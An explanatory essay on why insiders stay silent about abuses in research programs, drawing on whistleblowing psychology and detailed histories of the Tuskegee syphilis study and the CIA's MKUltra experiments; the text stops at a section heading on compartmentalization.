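# Why insiders stay silent about known risks in long-running research programs

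## What silence means and why people who know say nothing

Insider silence occurs when people who know of abuse or danger in their own organization do not tell anyone who could stop it. It can last for decades. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed some 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, and let the disease run its course, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. From 1953 to 1973, the Central Intelligence Agency ran MKUltra, which tested LSD and other means of controlling behavior, sometimes on people who did not know they were subjects. Biopreparat, a Soviet network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, developed biological weapons from the 1970s until 1992, although the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning them. Scientists at the American manufacturer 3M had evidence from the 1970s on that the company's fluorochemicals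 were in human blood, but the company did not announce until 2000 that it would stop making the main ones.

Hundreds or thousands of people knew at least part of what these programs were doing. A few objected, and most of the rest carried on or left quietly. The question of why insiders stay silent also applies to the companies that now train the most capable AI models, whose employees may learn of a danger well before any regulator does.

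### Insiders, voice and exit

An insider is a person who knows of a program's risks or abuses from working in it, working for it or overseeing it. Insiders include outside contractors and review board members as well as staff scientists.

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for what such a person can do in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how customers and members respond when a firm or organization gets worse. Exit means leaving, with or without saying why. Voice means raising the concern with someone who could act on it, inside or outside the organization. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people slower to leave. In later reflections on the book, Hirschman recalled having treated exit as generally having no drawback for the person leaving unless loyalty is present, and voice as typically demanding time, effort and perhaps money. That comparison favors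 exit, but an insider who silently resigns from a dangerous program leaves it unchanged and with one fewer possible objector. People can also combine the two, by resigning in order to speak or by speaking and then resigning when nothing happens.

Voice can be internal or external. Internal reporting means raising a concern with the organization's own managers, board, ethics office or hotline. Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act. In everyday use the word mostly refers to disclosure to a regulator, legislator or journalist, but researchers often also count reports to one's own supervisor. Retaliation is punishment for raising a concern, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit.

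Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, analyzed the answers of 42,020 US federal employees to a 2010 government questionnaire. Of these, 3,770 had personally seen or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. About a third of them (1,312) told nobody. Another 601 told only family, friends, co-workers or some unspecified person, so people who don't report a problem to those who could act may still discuss it with others. Of the 1,764 who did report to someone with authority, 1,405 reported only within their agency, and all but 87 of the 359 who went outside had also reported internally.

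### Five explanations

Five explanations for silence recur, and several can apply to the same person. Insiders may not see the act as wrong, may think that speaking is useless, or may fear the consequences. Secrecy imposed by law, contract or the way the work is divided may keep them from speaking. They may also stay silent out of loyalty to colleagues or to the mission.

People judge whether something is wrong partly by how others react. In an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke seeped under the door of a room where people were waiting. According to the online essay *Bystander Apathy*, 75% of people who were alone left to report it, but when three uninformed people sat together, anyone reported it only 38% of the time. A person sitting with two of the experimenters' confederates, who ignored the smoke, reported it 10% of the time. If three strangers had each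 acted as they would have alone, at least one would have reported the smoke about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). The gap between 98% and 38% is too large for chance, and it is usually explained by pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately doubt something but each takes the others' calm for approval. Inside an organization the calm can last for years, and it may merge with the normalization of deviance, in which a known hazard comes to look acceptable because it has not yet done visible harm.

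Someone who is sure that something is wrong may still leave it to others. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) recruited 72 New York University students for a supposed discussion of college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a small room. The other voices were recordings, and only one microphone worked at a time, so no student could know what anyone else was doing. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and, on a second turn, began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and tell an assistant in the corridor.

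In Darley and Latané's experiment, 85% of the students who thought they alone could hear the victim reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut off. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were. The average response time rose from 52 to 93 to 166 seconds across the three groups. Darley and Latané called the effect diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less bound to act because others also know. The students who did not report the seizure were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they asked whether the victim was all right. The supposed number of listeners predicted who helped, but scales for alienation, Machiavellianism and social responsibility did not.

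Darley and Latané also estimated the victim's chance of getting help, using the formula 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ for the chance that at least one of *n* listeners helps when each helps with probability *P*. With the end-of-seizure figures, the formula gives 85% for one listener, about 86% for two and about 84% for five. Having more listeners delayed help, badly in the first 45 seconds, but hardly changed the chance that it would come. So diffusion of responsibility cannot by itself explain how hundreds of people stay silent for decades. With that many insiders, at least one should speak up even if each has only a small chance of doing so. But the formula assumes that people act independently, and the smoke experiment suggests that people who can watch each other do not.

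The murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which prompted the research, did not happen as newspapers reported, with 38 witnesses looking on. An online psychology textbook's page on bystander apathy covers the correction, which does not invalidate the experiments. The podcast *Skeptoid* quotes a later cross-national study of video recordings of real public conflicts. At least one bystander intervened in about 90% of them, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. People in research programs, however, seldom see anything as clearly wrong as violence in the street.

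People interviewed about ordinary offices explain their silence by fear and futility. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs who were also studying for business degrees. Thirty-four of them had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their reasons included fear of a label such as "troublemaker" (30%), fear of damaging relationships (27.5%), the belief that speaking would change nothing (25%) and fear of retaliation (22.5%). Most had kept quiet about incompetent colleagues or pay, and the sample is small, so the percentages should not be applied to a weapons laboratory. The way speaking up can harm a person does seem to carry over. Milliken and colleagues describe how someone given such a label loses others' trust, then their cooperation, and soon does the job badly, all without any manager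 ordering a punishment.

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken had earlier tried to explain why whole organizations go quiet, in a 2000 paper that they condensed in *Sounds of Silence*. In their account, managers dislike bad news, especially from below, and many assume that subordinates are self-interested and that agreement is a sign of organizational health. Managers therefore ask for little criticism and react badly to what they get. Employees talk among themselves and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. They often exaggerate, for example by blaming a colleague's missed promotion on earlier dissent, whether or not the dissent was the cause. Top management, hearing nothing, may take the silence for consensus, so each side has apparent evidence for its mistaken belief and no reason to test it.

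Secrecy strengthens several of these causes at once. A confidentiality agreement (a contract not to reveal an organization's non-public information) or a secrecy law adds a legal penalty to the social ones. Compartmentalization, or dividing secret work so that each person learns only the part they need, keeps insiders from knowing enough to be sure. Dungan and colleagues found that federal employees were less likely to report an act when they had more doubts about their proof or about whether the act was serious enough. Secrecy also recreates the conditions of the intercom experiment, because people know or guess that others are aware but cannot confer with them.

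Loyalty differs from the other four explanations because it can make silence feel like the right thing to do. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) ran five studies with online workers. In one, they asked 135 people to recall a time when they had, or had not, reported someone they knew for a moral wrong. Independent coders found fairness among the reasons of 72% of those who reported and 5% of those who did not. They found loyalty among the reasons of 23% of those who reported and 49% of those who did not. People may describe their motives more favourably afterwards, but an experiment partly addresses this problem. In it, 157 workers wrote a short essay on the importance of either fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers, then judged a careless piece of work supposedly done by an earlier participant. Those who had written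 about fairness were more willing to report it, averaging 4.36 on a seven-point scale against 3.72, a moderate effect in a task with trivial stakes.

Loyalty can lead people to speak up as well as to stay silent. According to van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025), whistleblowing involves a choice between loyalty to a narrow group and loyalty to a wider one, such as the public. A doctor may feel bound both to colleagues on a study and to patients in general, and whether the doctor speaks up depends on which group they have in mind.

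### A rule for deciding whether to speak

Most of this fits into one simple rule. A person speaks when the chance of stopping the harm, times the importance of stopping it to that person, exceeds the chance of retaliation times its cost:

*p* × *B* > *q* × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that speaking stops the harm, *B* the importance of stopping it, *q* the chance of retaliation and *C* its severity. All four are the insider's own estimates and may be wrong. The numbers below are invented, and *B* and *C* share a scale of 0 to 100.

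| Invented case | *p* × *B* | *q* × *C* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.50 × 40 = 20 | Silence |
| A new law halves the chance of retaliation | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.25 × 40 = 10 | Silence |
| A regulator able to act raises the chance of effect | 0.25 × 100 = 25 | 0.50 × 40 = 20 | Voice |
| The same law, with a weaker regulator | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | 0.25 × 40 = 10 | Voice |

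At the starting point the right side is four times the left, so any single term has to improve more than fourfold before the left side is larger. Doubling the chance that speaking has an effect helps exactly as much as halving the chance of retaliation. But if an insider believes that speaking cannot change anything, *p* is zero, and even complete protection from retaliation gives them no reason to speak.

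The other explanations change the terms. For an insider who sees nothing wrong, *B* is close to zero. Secrecy raises *q* and *C*, and it lowers *p* by withholding proof. Diffusion of responsibility also lowers *p*, because only the difference made by one's own report counts. Suppose the insider in the third row thinks it 90% likely that someone else will report the same thing. The insider's report then adds only a tenth of 0.25, the left side falls to 2.5, and the insider waits. If everyone reasons this way, nobody reports. Loyalty needs its own term, because speaking harms colleagues whether or not anyone retaliates. A loyalty cost of 10 would raise the right side of the third row to 30, and the insider would again stay silent.

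The evidence for the left side of the rule is fairly good. According to the Government Publishing Office's summary, the main finding of *Blowing the Whistle*, a report on the same federal survey, is that employees are more likely to notify management when they believe management wants to know and will deal with the problem. A study by the whistleblowing researchers Marcia Miceli, Janet Near and colleagues also supports this side of the rule. According to the British magazine *The Psychologist*, the study suggested that organizations concentrate on protecting people after they report a problem, and could do more to teach them what counts as sufficient evidence and give them a sense of leverage.

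It is less clear how far fear of reprisal explains silence. The US Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, noted that about a third of employees who thought they had been identified as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals. *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, a guide from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, calls fear of reprisal and futility the dominant reasons for silence in every sector. Yet Dungan and colleagues found that fear of reprisal predicted what people said they would do in a hypothetical case, but not whether those who had seen wrongdoing had actually reported it. The strongest predictor of reporting was concern for people outside one's own group. These results need caution because the survey measured attitudes after the event, so having reported may have changed them. Employees who attached more importance to anonymity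 and protection were also less likely to report, and only 4% of the wrongdoing concerned public health or safety. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that fear fully explains silence just because it is the reason people most readily imagine.

Milliken and colleagues add that fear distorts any such calculation, because frightened people recall frightening cases more easily and so overestimate the danger.

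### The selection problem

Only programs that somebody exposed can be studied, because those that stayed secret left no hearings, released files or memoirs. Concerns that a manager took seriously in the first month never became scandals. The historical cases are therefore ones in which the silence lasted long enough to matter and then broke. Four such cases can show how silence held in a particular place and which of the five explanations the documents support there, but not how often insiders stay silent or how often speaking works. They may also make the person who finally spoke look more influential than such people usually are, because those who spoke and failed elsewhere are missing from the record.

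Surveys of ordinary employees help because they count people who saw something and kept quiet, but they miss people who didn't recognize a problem. The federal questionnaire asked whether employees had observed illegal or wasteful activity, and only those who answered yes could count as silent. An employee who saw such activity but thought it normal would have answered no and been counted among the 34,463 who reported observing none.

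## The Tuskegee syphilis study, 1932 to 1972

US Public Health Service doctors reported results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals from 1936 onward. No contract or secrecy law kept readers from objecting, but almost nobody did. Secrecy therefore cannot explain the silence about the study, though the doctors did deceive the men they were studying.

### What the doctors did

The study grew out of a treatment program. Around 1930 the Public Health Service and a Chicago charity, the Rosenwald Fund, tested Black residents of six Southern counties for syphilis and treated many of those who had it. The Depression ended the charity's support. *Racism and Research* (Brandt, 1978) recounts that Taliaferro Clark, who ran the Service's Venereal Disease Division, then saw in the untreated patients of Macon County, where Tuskegee lies, a "ready-made situation" for observing the disease. Clark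 planned a six-month study. In 1933 his successor, Raymond Vonderlehr, extended it, and the doctors decided to follow each man until death because they trusted only autopsies to confirm what syphilis had done to the organs. One of them, O. C. Wenger, wrote that they had "no further interest in these patients until they die."

The usual count is 399 men with syphilis and 201 uninfected controls. *An Opportunity of This Kind* (Reverby 2022), a history written for the Milbank Memorial Fund, a New York foundation that had helped pay for the study, counts about 624 men over the years, 427 of them infected. The doctors never told the infected men that they had syphilis or were in an experiment. They said the men had "bad blood," a local term for syphilis and several other ailments, and promised free care. At first the men received mercury ointment, which did not work, and some got small doses of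 an arsenic drug. Later they got aspirin and tonics. Before a painful diagnostic spinal tap, the men received a letter that called it their last chance for "special free treatment." From 1935 the fund paid about $50 per autopsy, and the doctors used the promise of burial money to win families' consent.

Doctors could already treat syphilis in 1932. The standard drugs, arsenic compounds and bismuth, were toxic but helped. According to Brandt, the leading specialist Joseph Earle Moore put the chance of progression, relapse or death in latent syphilis (the stage without symptoms) at 25 to 30% without treatment and about 5% with it. Moore still advised the study because he thought syphilis in Black patients was almost a different disease.

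By the mid-1940s doctors could cure early syphilis with penicillin, and by the mid-1950s they knew it also cured some latent cases, but the study's design did not change. The Public Health Service had been keeping treatment away from the men since 1934, when Vonderlehr asked local Black doctors not to treat them. During the Second World War the Army drafted several of the men and told them to start treatment. The digitized records described in Smithsonian magazine's *What Newly Digitized Records Reveal About the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* include Vonderlehr's letter asking the county health officer to talk to the draft board's chairman, an old friend. The board agreed to exempt 256 men from treatment.

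Some men in the study got penicillin anyway, often from doctors treating them for something else. White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, offers this as a correction to the usual account that none did. But according to Brandt, only 7.5% had received an adequate dose by 1952. Vonderlehr wrote to a colleague that he hoped antibiotics had not "interfered too much with this project."

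The doctors recorded the damage in their own papers. In 1936 they reported that only 16% of the infected men showed no sign of illness, against 61% of the controls. Ten years later they reported that the infected men were nearly twice as likely as the controls to have died. Brandt estimates that at least 28 men, and perhaps more than 100, died directly of syphilis. The higher figure is extrapolated from a 1955 paper that attributed about 30% of deaths among the infected men to the disease. Applied to all 399 infected men, that share would be about 120 deaths. *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005) reports that 40 wives caught syphilis and 19 children were born with it.

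### Who knew, and what they believed

The Service's leaders knew about the study. Thomas Parran, surgeon general from 1936 to 1948, wrote to the Milbank Fund for money to continue it. Leroy Burney worked on the study as a young officer in the 1930s, became surgeon general, and was president of the Fund when the study became public. Several other surgeons general sat on the Fund's boards. So most of the people in a position to question the study had approved it, worked on it or asked for its funding.

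The study's doctors had information about the harm. In 1950 Wenger said that they had contributed to the men's ailments and "shortened their lives." According to Brandt, the doctors believed that the men would never have sought or completed treatment, so the study merely observed what would have happened anyway. The men's eagerness for the care on offer contradicted this belief from the first months, but the doctors kept it. Reverby argues that the doctors were also reluctant to give up their data, and that the autopsies let them think of themselves as excellent scientists.

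The Tuskegee Institute, a respected Black college, let the study use its hospital and its name. Eugene Dibble, the hospital's medical director, told the Institute's principal that the work would have worldwide significance and that the Institute would get credit for it. Reverby suggests that Dibble also had a financial motive, because his patients were poor, treatment was expensive, and a finding that late-stage patients did not need it would have freed money for other things.

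Eunice Rivers, a Black public health nurse and Institute graduate, knew the men better than anyone. She drove them to examinations, gave out the tonics and persuaded families to permit autopsies. Brandt thinks Rivers did not fully understand the danger. Reverby cites evidence that she helped some men find treatment, though the historian James Jones disputes this. Rivers was also something like a private nurse to the families, who could call her when anyone fell ill. Quitting would have meant losing her job and leaving the families without a nurse, so loyalty to the men may have kept her in the study.

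Local doctors had the lists of subjects, but not everyone who helped knew what the study was. Joshua Williams, an intern who took blood samples in 1932, told a federal panel four decades later that he had thought it was a service for people in the area.

Readers of medical journals were the largest group who knew about the study. Reverby counts 13 articles about it between 1936 and 1973. One of them, in 1954, put the loss of life expectancy among untreated men aged 25 to 50 at about 17%. Later articles called the men "volunteers." Readers risked little by writing a letter, so if fear had been the main cause of silence, they should have been the first to complain. Most seem to have seen nothing wrong. Paul Cornely, the first Black president of the American Public Health Association, taught the study to medical students at Howard University, and neither he nor his students objected. He told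 an interviewer in 1989 that he had considered himself an activist, "yet here right under my nose something is happening and I'm blind."

Pluralistic ignorance would require private doubts, and Cornely remembered none. His recollection fits better with a profession that accepted the study, where each article that drew no objection made the next seem more normal. An official of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which took over the study in 1957, called it "completely accepted" by American medicine, according to an Associated Press obituary of Peter Buxtun in the Australian newspaper The Standard.

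### The first objections

In 1955 a physician named Count Gibson heard a Public Health Service official say openly that the men did not know they were going without treatment. Gibson wrote to object and found the reply unsatisfactory. According to Smithsonian magazine, colleagues warned him that challenging such powerful men could damage his career, and he dropped the matter. This is the clearest case at Tuskegee of fear silencing someone who had already seen the problem.

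Irwin Schatz, a Detroit cardiologist four years out of medical school, read about the study in the *Archives of Internal Medicine*. He told the Hawaiian news site Civil Beat (2013) that he had to reread the article several times to be sure he had understood it. On June 11, 1965, he wrote to the article's senior author, Donald Rockwell (National Library of Medicine catalog entry *M38-10*). In three sentences, Schatz said he was "utterly astounded" that physicians would leave a potentially fatal disease untreated, and suggested that the Service reconsider its moral judgment.

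Portside's *Irwin Schatz, 83, Rare Critic of Tuskegee Study, Is Dead* reports that Anne Yobs of the CDC, Rockwell's co-author, told her superiors that the letter was the first of its type and that she did not plan to answer it. Gibson had complained ten years earlier, so either Yobs did not know of his letter or did not count it. The agency thus treated Schatz as an isolated critic. He had no way to learn that someone else had complained, and he did not pursue the matter. His letter stayed in the files until *The Wall Street Journal* obtained it in 1972 through a freedom-of-information request. Schatz later said that he wished he had followed it through. Reverby doubts that it would have mattered, because the researchers "really didn't think they were doing anything wrong."

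Buxtun had the advantage of working for the Service, where he took a job in San Francisco in 1965 tracing the sexual contacts of syphilis patients and persuading them to get tested and treated. *Tuskegee Truth Teller*, an article in The American Scholar by the bioethicist Carl Elliott, recounts what followed, drawing on interviews with Buxtun. In the coffee room, Buxtun overheard a colleague describing a man in Alabama who was plainly insane and whose family had taken him to a doctor. The doctor gave him penicillin, which angered Service officials because the man was a research subject. Buxtun telephoned the CDC and asked for everything it had on the study, and someone mailed him about ten reports.

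Buxtun, whose Jewish father had taken the family out of Czechoslovakia, read the reports in a library alongside the record of the Nuremberg trials of Nazi doctors, then wrote a comparison of the two. Buxtun recalled that his supervisor responded by asking him to forget the supervisor's name when the trouble started, because the supervisor had a family and wanted to keep his job.

In November 1966 Buxtun wrote to William Brown, the head of the Service's venereal disease section, and asked whether anyone had told the men what the study was. Brown drafted a reply describing them as volunteers who were free to leave, but apparently never sent it. In March 1967 he ordered Buxtun to Atlanta, where John Cutler, an assistant surgeon general who had helped run the study, lectured him, saying that the work was serious and the men were volunteers. Buxtun read aloud an admission in one of Cutler's own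 reports that the men would not have cooperated without the "suasion" of burial money. Cutler said that a colleague must have written it.

This is Buxtun's account, given nearly 50 years later. He did not lose his job over the meeting, but he believed it was meant to get rid of him, and he had already thought about having to find work in another city. He left in 1968 and went to law school.

### Why Buxtun had so few counterparts

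Elliott argues more broadly in The American Scholar that medical whistleblowers are rare and that their profession often vilifies them. Colleagues at McGill University kept quiet for a decade while the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron subjected patients to drug-induced comas and repeated electroshock. In 1966 the Harvard anesthesiologist Henry Beecher described 22 abusive studies that had all appeared in journals, seemingly without ethical objection.

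Retaliation is one reason insiders stay silent, and Elliott collects figures on it from neighboring fields. Researchers at the universities of Chicago and Toronto examined 216 corporate frauds. In more than 82% of the cases with a named employee who had reported the fraud, the employee was fired, left under duress or suffered some other penalty. In a survey of nurses who had reported misconduct, 28% had received a formal reprimand, all had met informal retaliation such as ostracism, and 10% said they had been asked to see a psychiatrist. Elliott knew of no comparable study of whistleblowers in clinical research but assumed, plausibly, that the results would be similar. All these figures describe people who reported, so they don't show how many others stayed silent out of fear.

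Many bystanders to research abuse are tenured professors, whom a university cannot easily dismiss, yet they also stay silent. To explain this, Elliott cites an experiment by psychologists in Amsterdam, Padua and Palo Alto. A man posing as a scientist asked Dutch students to recruit friends for a study of sensory deprivation. He told them that the pilot had left people panicked and hallucinating, and that he had refused two subjects' pleas to stop because stopping would have ruined his data. He then left the students alone with time to think and a form for sending anonymous objections to the university's research committee. When the psychologists described the situation to another group of students, more than 96% predicted that they would refuse, report the scientist or both. Of the students who faced him, more than three-quarters wrote the recruiting message and only one in ten reported him.

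Fear and a sense of futility do not explain the result well, because the form was anonymous and the committee had not yet approved the study. The psychologists concluded that people mostly do what a seemingly legitimate authority expects of them. Elliott concedes that a student who has just met a scientist is a poor stand-in for a doctor with years to reflect. Still, the finding is consistent with the federal survey, in which fear of reprisal did not predict who had reported wrongdoing, and with the silence of people who read about the Tuskegee study in journals and faced little risk in objecting.

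Buxtun's position helps explain why he spoke out. He was not a doctor, so nobody had trained him to regard senior doctors as his superiors. He had no plans for a career in public health, and his own bosses had no part in the study. His job was to tell infected people to get penicillin, so it was hard for him to miss the contradiction in a study that withheld it. Elliott also credits his persistence, since Gibson and Schatz each wrote once and stopped. But Buxtun also had a practical advantage over them, because as an employee he could telephone the CDC and receive the documents that a reporter would later need.

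### The 1969 meeting

Buxtun wrote to Brown again in November 1968, seven months after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. This time he stressed that all the men were Black, which he called "political dynamite." Brown did not answer, but Buxtun's complaints led the CDC's director, David Sencer, to call a meeting on February 6, 1969, to decide whether the study should continue.

Everyone at the meeting was a physician or a statistician except Clyde Kiser, a sociologist from the Milbank Fund. Reverby quotes Jones's observation that none of them was Black, none had training in medical ethics and none mentioned the Public Health Service's own guidelines on human experimentation. They talked for three hours, and Sencer repeatedly asked whether they should now treat the men.

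There were several arguments for continuing the study. Brown said autopsies had shown syphilis to be the main cause of only seven deaths, although he admitted that many of the autopsies were inaccurate. (Reverby counts 15 such deaths by 1969 from the men's death certificates.) Some specialists feared that treatment could cause the Herxheimer reaction, in which dying syphilis bacteria release toxins that can harm the patient. According to Kiser's notes, someone said the men had too little education for anyone to explain informed consent to them. The ophthalmologist J. Lawton Smith said, "You will never have another study like this; take advantage of it."

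One participant dissented. Gene Stollerman, chair of medicine at the University of Tennessee's medical school, called the study a "hot potato" on racial and public-relations grounds. He wondered whether the men could sue and wanted the matter resolved as soon as possible. Brandt also records that one doctor argued the Service should end the study and treat the men. Kiser told Sencer that nobody would start such a study now, because "the public conscience would not accept it," but recommended that the Fund keep paying. The group's consensus was to continue, and Sencer did so, partly because he saw no other way to honor the promise of burial money to the families.

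Sencer also sent two advisers to explain the study to the county's mostly Black medical society. Nobody knows exactly what happened there, because the minutes are missing. The briefing became news in 1995, when President Clinton nominated Henry Foster, who had sat on the society's board, as surgeon general. Foster said he first heard of the study in 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foster Nomination Is Hit by Flap Over Syphilis Study*. Another doctor, Luther McRae, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that Foster was in the room, leaned back and rolled his eyes, but did not object. The White House disputed this. If McRae was right, the meeting was a small case of pluralistic ignorance, in which a dismayed doctor kept quiet and Sencer came away believing local doctors supported the study.

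By then officials could see that outsiders might object. The minutes of a 1965 CDC meeting already included a ready answer to questions about race, which was that treatment would no longer help the men. In July 1970 Yobs, who had declined to answer Schatz, recommended that Sencer close the study, citing a growing sensitivity to possible criticism. Two months later James Lucas, the assistant chief of the venereal disease branch, wrote that nothing learned from the study would "prevent, find, or cure a single case of infectious syphilis." He recommended continuing the study anyway, with 149 men still alive. By this stage officials no longer claimed much for the science, and the study continued mainly because it was already under way.

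### From Buxtun to the Associated Press

Buxtun kept telling people about the study. According to *This Date in UCSF History* (1994), a report in the student newspaper *Synapse* of a talk he gave, he could not persuade any lawyer he knew to take the case, and the CDC warned him that publicity would inflame racial tension. When he described the study to some reporters over pizza, one of them asked him to give them a break.

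At a dinner party in 1972, Buxtun told Edith Lederer about the study. She was a friend who had been at the Associated Press for about six months. By Buxtun's account, the fact that all the men were Black caught her attention. She asked for documents, and he drove her to his apartment and showed her the reports. Lederer took them to her bureau chief, who wanted a more experienced reporter on the story, so she sent them to Jean Heller in Washington. The Associated Press published Heller's article on July 25, 1972, and *The New York Times* put it on the front page.

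### What the newspaper story changed

Most of the medical facts in Heller's story had already appeared in journals, so new facts cannot explain its effect. The reaction of doctors supports this. They had read about the study for 36 years without complaint, and Jay Katz, a Yale bioethicist who sat on the federal panel that followed, noted that the profession mostly ignored it even after the exposure. The one long editorial he found, in the *Southern Medical Journal*, exonerated the study and blamed an "irresponsible press."

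The newspaper story reached the study's subjects, as the journal articles had not. Reporters found one of them, a Macon County farmer named Charlie Pollard, at a horse auction. Pollard realized that day that he had been a subject, and the next morning he went to see Fred Gray, a civil rights lawyer in Tuskegee. The subjects had far more reason to object than any reader of the *Archives of Internal Medicine*. Gibson, Schatz and Buxtun had all complained to the people running the study, but the newspaper story also reached people with power over the Public Health Service. Senator William Proxmire called the study "a moral and ethical nightmare," and Senator Edward Kennedy took testimony about it in hearings on health care.

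Plain language helped make the moral problem visible. Martha Solomon, a scholar of speech communication whom Reverby cites, found that the conventions of scientific writing had hidden it. "Untreated syphilis in the male Negro" reads as the name of a condition, whereas Heller's headline, "Syphilis Victims in U.S. Study Went Untreated for 40 Years," described something a government had done to people. Timing probably mattered too, since by 1972 the civil rights movement had changed what white editors and readers would notice, and trust in institutions was falling. It is hard to say how much timing mattered, because nobody had offered the documents to a national news agency in 1955 or 1965.

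### The inquiry, the settlement and the 1974 law

In August 1972, the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which oversaw the Service, appointed an advisory panel of nine people, five of them Black. The government ended the study about four months after Heller's story, when 74 of the infected men were still living. In June 1973, the panel reported that the study had been "ethically unjustified" from the start, that its results were meager compared with the known risks, and that the men should have received penicillin.

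Brandt thinks the panel missed the central fact, which is that the doctors had lied to the men and the men believed they were receiving treatment. Letters in the National Archives make this clear. The panel wrote instead that "submitting voluntarily is not informed consent," as if the men had volunteered for research without hearing enough about it. Brandt adds that the panel treated the study as a well-intentioned aberration and never asked why it had lasted 40 years.

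Gray sued the federal government, the state of Alabama, several of the doctors and the Milbank Fund in July 1973, but not the Tuskegee Institute or the Black staff. A court dismissed the claims against the Fund on a technicality, and Gray settled with the federal government for $10 million. According to Reverby, each surviving man with syphilis received $37,500, and surviving controls and the estates of infected men who had died received $15,000 each. The families of dead controls received $5,000.

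*Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* describes how the Tuskegee disclosures helped lead to hearings, after which Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. The act created a commission to write principles for research on people. Researchers with federal money now had to obtain their subjects' consent and submit their plans to a review board, so that someone outside the study would examine it. The reforms did much less to help insiders who saw something wrong. More than 40 years later, Elliott wrote that the federal oversight system still had no formal way of handling whistleblowers' complaints, and that no federal statute protected people who exposed abusive research at their own institutions.

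## The CIA's MKUltra experiments, 1953 to 1973

Unlike the Tuskegee study, which any doctor could read about in a medical journal, MKUltra was secret. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) divided the work so finely that most people involved could not have described the program. Most of the outside scientists did not know who was paying them, and few CIA employees knew that the agency was drugging Americans without their knowledge. The drugging went on for about ten years.

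### What the program did

Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, approved MKUltra in April 1953 on a proposal from Richard Helms, a senior officer in the clandestine branch. The chemist Sidney Gottlieb ran it from the Technical Services Staff, which developed drugs, poisons and devices for spies. Officials justified the program as a defense, having heard that Communist interrogators used drugs on prisoners and that the Soviet Union was trying to buy up the world's LSD. One officer later recalled that "we were literally terrified." But Helms's proposal already included offensive uses, such as discrediting people, extracting information and implanting suggestions. By the early 1960s the program no longer depended on the original fear, and John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist, had concluded that so-called brainwashing relied on isolation and long interrogation, without any special drug.

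The best figures on MKUltra's size come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977). This hearing record also reprints findings of the Church Committee, the Senate panel that had investigated the intelligence agencies two years earlier. Stansfield Turner, then the CIA's director, counted 149 subprojects, 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions, including 44 colleges or universities, 12 hospitals and 3 prisons. Senator Edward Kennedy put the number of institutions at 86.

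Much of the work was harmless, such as library searches, sleep research and a study of how magicians distract an audience. Fourteen subprojects definitely tested drugs or alcohol on volunteers, and 19 more probably did. Six tested them on people without their knowledge. Some volunteers had little freedom to refuse. At a federal center for addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, prisoners took hallucinogens and received the drug they were addicted to as a reward.

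Turner dated MKUltra from 1953 to 1964, but some of the research continued under the name MKSEARCH until at least 1967. The later date, 1973, is when the CIA destroyed the files.

Gottlieb recruited George White, a federal narcotics agent, for the tests on unsuspecting people. The National Security Archive (2024), a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, describes how White posed as a bohemian artist named Morgan Hall, lured people to safe houses and slipped them LSD and other drugs. The CIA paid for the two safe houses, in New York and San Francisco, and for two-way mirrors. No doctor was present. Gottlieb estimated in 1979 that there had been about 40 tests on unwitting people, but too few records survive to check the figure.

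### The death of Frank Olson

In May 1953 Helms told the Technical Services Staff that LSD was "dynamite" and that he wanted to know whenever anyone planned to use it. His superior, Frank Wisner, sent a memo requiring his own approval for its use. That November Gottlieb used LSD with only his immediate supervisor's consent, at a cabin retreat in Maryland with Army scientists who worked on biological weapons for the CIA. His deputy, Robert Lashbrook, put the drug in a bottle of Cointreau, and Gottlieb told the guests it contained LSD about 20 minutes after they had finished drinking.

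Frank Olson, one of the Army scientists, became severely depressed and showed signs of paranoia. His superior, Vincent Ruwet, asked Lashbrook for help. Lashbrook took Olson to New York to see Harold Abramson, an allergist with no degree in psychiatry. Abramson had a CIA clearance and had studied LSD with indirect funding from the agency. Early on November 28, Olson fell to his death from the tenth-floor hotel room he shared with Lashbrook. The official verdict was suicide, which members of his family have questioned.

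Lashbrook called Gottlieb before calling the hotel desk. He told the police he did not know why Olson had killed himself, but that Olson had ulcers. The CIA worked to get the family death benefits and did not tell them about the LSD.

Lawrence Houston, the CIA's general counsel, complained in writing of a "very casual attitude" in Gottlieb's unit and called the lack of precautions "culpable negligence." Dulles then wrote critical letters to Gottlieb and to the official who had approved the experiment. A messenger delivered the letters, and the two men read them and gave them back. Helms was told in a note that "these are not reprimands," and nothing went into anyone's personnel file. The Church Committee found no sign that the episode had hurt anyone's career.

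Dulles signed the letters on February 12, 1954. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence record, the inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, reviewed a report on Subproject 3 the same day. In the report, the officers Dulles had just criticized said one of their aims was to watch unwitting people being questioned after they were given a drug. Subproject 3 was White's operation, and it continued until 1963.

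### How compartmentalization worked

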